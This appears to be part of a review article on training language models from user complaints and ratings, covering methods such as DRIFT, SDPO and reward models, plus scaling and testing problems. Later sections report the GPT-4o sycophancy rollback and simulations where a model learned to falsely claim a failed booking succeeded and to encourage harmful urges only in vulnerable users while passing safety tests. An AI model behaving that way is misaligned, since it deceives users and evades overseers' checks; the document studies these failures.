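DRIFT builds preference pairs from users' complaints and the model's own new answers. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 had labelled about 12 per cent of conversations as containing dissatisfaction and 5 per cent as containing satisfaction. Wang and colleagues first train on 491 conversations in which a revised answer satisfied a user who had complained. Then, for each complaint, they use the answer that caused it as the rejected response and sample a new answer from the current model as the chosen one, without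 checking whether it is better. The prompt for the new answer includes the complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of DPO, they repeat the process with new answers from the updated model.

The table compares DRIFT with two other ways of building pairs. SPIN uses answers that satisfied users as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Iterative DPO uses the model's answers for both, but includes the user's complaint in the prompt only when generating the chosen response. The scores, taken after two training rounds of about 4,000 examples each, are from WildBench, in which an AI judge marks answers to difficult requests from real users.

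| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |

With all of the roughly 11,000 complaints, DRIFT scored 51.7 with the smaller model and 58.3 with the larger one, which passed GPT-4o mini's 57.1. Longer answers may explain part of the improvement. On AlpacaEval 2, the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 8.7 points, but by only 1.4 points after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. Its average answer on WildBench grew by about a fifth.

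It is also doubtful that the complaints themselves caused the improvement. The logged answers came from older OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores only 30.0 on WildBench. SPIN trains the Qwen models towards such answers and DRIFT trains them away, so DRIFT might do better even if the rejected answers had satisfied users. Other results from Wang and colleagues add to this doubt. Leaving the complaint and the instruction out of the prompt lowered the smaller model's score only from 51.7 to 51.0. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4 and no users, where the larger model scored 59.3. Isolating the effect of dissatisfaction would require running DRIFT with logged answers that nobody complained about.

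Wang and colleagues report that DRIFT also keeps more variety than SPIN or iterative DPO. They sampled 128 responses to each of 50 prompts, and DRIFT's responses covered a larger share of the range of meanings that scored highly. They did not include the model before training, so the comparison does not show how much of the original diversity survived.

### Does it help to read the complaint?

The three methods differ in how much they rely on the content of feedback. SDPO depends on it entirely, the first version of RLHI uses it to write revisions, and DRIFT can do nearly as well without it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the value of this content by having GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. The model was given either the request alone or the request with the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned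 two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 answers of each kind.

With WildChat data, reading the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 for Vicuna and from 5.77 to 6.32 for Mistral. It lowered scores on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

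*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. If training pairs the first message with the vegan recipe, the model could learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. An AI classifier labelled only 47.9 per cent of the feedback in the paper's sample as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

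However, the same researchers argue that tests with AI judges underrate feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into correct answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Then they asked models to improve the answers with and without a user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86 per cent of the errors without feedback and 96 per cent with it, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B went from 43 to 78 per cent. On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the rate from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen.

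A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions of each answer. In the real cases where only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, it chose that revision 34 per cent of the time for Gemini's answers and 54 per cent for Qwen's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that a judge tends to miss problems that a similar model could not fix unaided, and that it gives too much credit for style.

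If they are right, the benchmark results for SDPO and RLHI may understate what the models trained with them learned. The evidence is solid for the inserted errors, where the AI and a human annotator agreed closely on whether a revision had fixed the problem. It is much weaker for real complaints, where agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect). The study also revised individual answers without training any model, so it does not explain away the losses that Liu and colleagues found after training.

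### How much reward remains

The most direct way to use follow-ups is to train a reward model on them. For WildReward, Peng and colleagues had an AI model sort WildChat follow-ups by how satisfied the user seemed, and trained on the 186,000 answers that had drawn a clear reaction. On a test of choosing correct answers over wrong ones written in a more attractive style, their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.7 per cent, compared with 62.8 for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a more general test it scored 86.0, below most of the eight.

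User complaints can also easily weaken safety. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which such an objection had given a justified refusal a bad label. With those labels corrected, a smaller version of the reward model preferred the refusal to a harmful answer 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with only 28.5 per cent without the corrections.

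SDPO, RLHI and DRIFT each use less of a reward than this, but to different degrees.

| Method | What decides which answer is better | Reward | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | The same model after it has read the follow-up | No reward model | AI judges and automatic checks; simulated users for personalisation |
| RLHI, revisions | The user's complaint, then a reward model that filters the revisions | Reward model for filtering, implicit reward in DPO | AI judges and ten people |
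| RLHI, profiles | A reward model that reads the user's profile | Reward model, then implicit reward in DPO | AI judges and ten people |
| DRIFT | GPT-4's label of the user's reaction | Implicit reward in DPO | AI judges |

RLHI filters out any revision that the reward model scores below the original, along with pairs that look low-quality. Without this filtering, the gain on the test with WildChat users shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. RLHI therefore relies on a conventional reward model even when users' words guide the revisions.

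Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that SDPO implicitly maximises a reward too, namely the user's own. They assume that a user chooses a next message o with probability proportional to p(o|x) · exp r(x, y, o), and that the model takes account of that message as Bayes' rule would. The average advantage of a response is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the user's average reward and Z(x, y) normalises the probabilities. But Z depends on the response, so it can cancel the reward. If one answer were worth 10 to the user whatever they said next, and another were worth −10, both would have an average advantage of zero.

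Bayes' rule would also often favour the wrong answer. A user is far more likely to reply "I said YES or NO only" to a long answer than to a short one, so seeing that reply should make the long answer more probable. SDPO works because its prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance, and the model follows that instruction. The method therefore relies for its judgement on the model's existing ability to interpret a complaint, which comes from earlier training. This fits the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who saw smaller and less consistent gains in models that were weaker at following instructions.

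### Personal and changing preferences

Annotators usually compare two answers to a question someone else asked, whereas the user who asked it can run the code and report the error, or remember that last week's explanation was too technical. Users also differ in what they want. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues inferred that 60 per cent preferred expert-level answers and 24 per cent answers for beginners, while 50 per cent preferred long answers and 36 per cent short ones. A single reward that averages over these preferences will suit many users poorly.

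Learning from more people seems to help even when the amount of data stays the same. RLHI worked better with conversations from 1,268 users than with the same number of conversations from ten users, and Peng and colleagues' reward models improved when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether SDPO can adapt a model to one person. Qwen3 4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing, and learned from each reply. A larger Qwen model played the user and judged the results. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent of the time after 200. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to the change, which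 a fixed set of annotations could not have recorded.

Compatible preferences can also accumulate. In a third experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a user who introduced three preferences one after another: no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. Each preference had 500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier habits as it learned the later ones.

These simulated users were much easier to learn from than real ones. They had instructions to comment only on whether the answer fitted their profile, so almost every message was relevant feedback. The judge also had to ignore factual accuracy. In some cases, putting the profile in the prompt worked about as well as training. Learning from replies is more useful when users cannot describe their preferences in advance, as with some of the participants GPT-4 interviewed about email addresses.

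A later method, *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), combines training with a written profile, which is a list of hypotheses about what the user wants. The model is trained to match the predictions it makes when it also sees the user's next message. Because the profile is in the prompt for both sets of predictions, the model has to learn only what the message adds to it. The model also has the profile available when it answers.

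## Why interaction-based methods are hard to scale

Researchers have tried interaction-based methods on volunteers, simulated users and public chat logs, but a commercial assistant has to work for far more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### The effort behind each result

A writer who steers a base model with Loom reads five continuations for every one they keep. A text of 1,000 tokens, built from 50-token pieces, takes 20 choices and 5,000 tokens of reading. The reading takes about 15 minutes at normal speed, not counting editing or backtracking, and the next person who wants a similar text has to start again. By contrast, about 40 contractors gave their judgements once for InstructGPT, and every later user benefited without having to repeat that work.

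Reward optimisation therefore avoids this obstacle, but it gives everyone much the same behaviour. OpenAI concedes that no single default can suit every preference of so many people. Some kinds of interaction also take much less effort than Loom. GPT-4's interviews took five minutes and often captured preferences better than a written paragraph did. If all 500 million users did one, the interviews would take about 42 million hours in total, but each person would spend only five minutes and could reuse the result. Training on conversations spreads the effort further, since one user's correction can improve the answers that others get.

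### Careless clicks

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and note that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Some chatbots show users two answers and ask which is better. Users are well placed to judge, but they have no reason to read both answers and may pick either one just to continue the conversation. A company can check hired annotators by including questions with known answers or by repeating questions, but it can't check users this way because they choose their own prompts.

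Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless users. The two answers come from models of different strength, so a careful user should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. For user j, the model of behaviour is

P(user j picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + ηⱼ(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick that answer, and ηⱼ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. Someone who picks it 31 times appears to have an attentiveness of 0.5.

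With only 50 clicks, luck can easily move that count by three or four. Cai and Li therefore estimate how attentiveness is distributed across all users and combine this with each person's record. Their algorithm alternates between inferring each user's attentiveness from the current estimate of the distribution and refitting the distribution to those inferences. The developer then drops the least attentive users and trains on the remaining comparisons with DPO.

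Researchers cannot separate a user's attentiveness from the gap between the models (measured by μ) using clicks alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen examples.

One test of the method used 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and a coin toss made the careless ones. Keeping only the most attentive 80 per cent of users raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the data. When both answers came from the same model, filtering brought no gain, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

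The simulation leaves out differences in taste. A careful reader who likes short answers might choose the weaker model half the time, and the filter would treat them as someone clicking at random. The filter could discard the minority preferences that are a main reason for asking users. It also can't detect people who read carefully but reward the wrong thing.

Liu and colleagues found that sincere reactions can be a poor signal too. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models directly on whether users had praised or criticised an answer. With WildChat data, Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 5.08. With LMSYS-Chat-1M data, Vicuna's MT-Bench score did not change and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Some of the praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from users encouraging a model to break its safety rules.

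Prompts that drew complaints were not especially useful for training. When Liu and colleagues trained models on GPT-4o mini's new answers to randomly chosen prompts instead, WildBench scores were higher in all four comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues defend user feedback by showing that even a vague complaint helps a model revise an answer. Given 400 deliberately damaged answers, Qwen3 8B repaired 49 per cent with no feedback, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what was wrong and 81 per cent when told how to fix it. The vaguest complaint therefore produced about a third of the improvement that full instructions did. However, every complaint in the test was justified, and real users' complaints often aren't.

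The data for reward optimisation is also noisy, because paid labellers often disagree, but their employer can train, test and replace them.

### Rewards for pleasing the user

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, between 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

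OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed.

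OpenAI's automated tests of the update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the experts' unease. It therefore used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

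Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced much worse behaviour in simulations, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly let an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talk to simulated users, collected ratings, and trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone and approved of replies that supported the urge, so the model learned to encourage them. The model had started with safety training, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

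Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drugs-and-violence experiment with only 2 per cent of users open to manipulation. The model learned to identify those users from the information it had about them and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The experiment did not use the RLHF objective, but that objective shows why such a small minority can be enough. It has a separate optimum for every prompt, so the best response to a vulnerable user depends on that user's reward, not on how many such users there are.

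Safeguards sometimes replaced one harmful behaviour with another. When GPT-4o mini removed harmful conversations from the booking data before training, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

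All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be gullible. The results show what a model can learn from gullible users' feedback, but not how common such feedback is. The GPT-4o episode is evidence of a milder effect among real users.

Paid labellers also tend to prefer agreement, so reward optimisation faces this obstacle too. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it may have a history to exploit, and OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Learning from what users say, as SDPO does, rather than from whether they approve, should weaken the incentive to flatter but cannot remove it, because people also object to justified refusals and corrections.

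### Requests spread over several messages

Methods that learn what a user wants through conversation need a model that can combine information from several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete requests into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. The right answer is five hours, because 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and may stick to that approach afterwards.

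Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Listing the same pieces in one message preserved about 95 per cent of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. They ran every conversation ten times. Performance in the better runs fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses and then relied too much on their own earlier answers. Even splitting a request into two messages caused the problem.

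Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the tests, the loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) then made the conversations more realistic by letting simulated users change their minds or move on to a related task. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy in per cent, with each kind of change happening twice in a conversation.

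| Change during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

With 50 to 200 problems per column, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, GPT 5.5 lost only 3 points in mathematics when details came late, so the original problem has nearly disappeared there, though it remains large in web search. In mathematics and database work, switching tasks is now a bigger problem than late details.

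Long conversations can also undo earlier successes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that in eight-turn programming sessions, 40 to 73 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, lost behaviour that had been correct earlier. A user who asks for one improvement may not notice that it has broken something else.

When software restated everything GPT 5.5 needed to know in each message, the model's accuracy on database queries with switched tasks rose from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when it received a single message. Laban's team advises users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarise their requests, then start a new conversation with the summary. This works around the problem but makes more work for the user.

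Training may be a better remedy. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, use the fact that a model does well when it gets all the information at once. They first fine-tune it to ask for missing details instead of guessing. Then they give it each problem in two forms, with all the facts in a single message and with the facts spread over a conversation. They train its predictions for the final answer in the conversation to match its predictions from the single message. This needs neither a reward nor a stronger teacher model. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the lost performance on school mathematics. A little further training also recovered most of the lost performance on database queries and tool use. The conversations only revealed details gradually, so the study doesn't show whether the method works when users change their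 minds.

Multi-turn failure affects reward-trained assistants as much as any others, and rewards for single replies may make it worse by encouraging early answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested models that look up documents, offers some hope that the failure is avoidable, because at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance in conversation. Users of an ordinary assistant can also protect themselves by writing one complete request, but this doesn't help people who discover what they want only by talking to the model.

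### Work that users cannot judge

Most people can tell whether a summary is too long, but not whether a proof or a large program is correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had this problem when checking AI revisions of answers about mathematics and programming. Their two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, had more time and usually more expertise than ordinary users, but 16 of the 110 answers in one check still fell outside their knowledge. The annotators also said they could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new faults. They found comparing two long answers directly so difficult that the researchers abandoned human comparisons.

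Agents make this harder because they can work for hours or in large teams while people send few messages. In the software repair tests by Tack and colleagues, most agents could use their tools up to 100 times between user messages. GPT 5.1 solved 72 per cent of the tasks when given a complete request but none when the request changed partway through. It often used up its allowance, mostly on searching through files. A user who sees only the final result can say that it is wrong, but the complaint doesn't reveal much about which of a hundred actions caused the failure. If the agent hides a failed step, as in the booking experiment, the user may reward it.

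An AI judge could check the work on the user's behalf, but it tends to miss errors that a similar model could not fix unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked judges to choose between a repaired answer and one that still contained an error Qwen3 8B could not fix alone. Qwen itself chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 81 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, however, a developer has no stronger judge to use.

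RLHF has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. But a developer can pay an expert to spend a day on a single comparison, because the result influences a model that everyone uses. Verifiable rewards avoid human judgement where a test or a known answer exists.

### Testing before release

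Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of prompts before release, which reveals little about behaviour that appears only with certain users or late in a conversation. Williams and colleagues trained a model with a group of users of whom 2 per cent were open to manipulation. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not include the cues that triggered its harmful advice.

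If one conversation in 10,000 triggers a harmful response, a developer would need about 30,000 random conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Simulating that many would be cheap, since Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulations for about $5,000. Making the simulated users realistic is harder, especially for an outside evaluator. Williams and colleagues argue that reliable detection requires conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer has.

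A model that keeps learning from its users is also hard to test because it keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and put each candidate through automated tests, expert review and a trial with a small number of users. A model that changed every day would need the same checks every day. If each person had their own version of the weights, there would be no single model to test. Developers can instead collect feedback, train on it in batches and test each new version before release, but the model then adapts more slowly.

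The GPT-4o update went through this kind of review and still failed, so reward optimisation does not guarantee a safe release. But it has the practical advantage of producing one set of weights for everyone, which allowed OpenAI to restore the previous version within about a day. Undoing a fault in millions of personalised models could also erase what each had learned about its user. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good.

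Privacy limits both testing and training. A correction is useless without the request before it, so a company that wants to learn from corrections has to keep whole conversations, which may include medical, financial or family matters. Deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations can leak private information, and they ask others to use their method only for research. They also had to use conversations with older models because no public logs from newer ones were available.

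Developers who pay annotators to write the prompts as well as judge the answers avoid most of these privacy problems. Developers who learn from users can sometimes collect less data. For example, Cai and Li estimate attentiveness only from how often each person chose each model, so a company could identify careless users without reading what anyone wrote. It would still need the prompts and both answers to train on the remaining comparisons.
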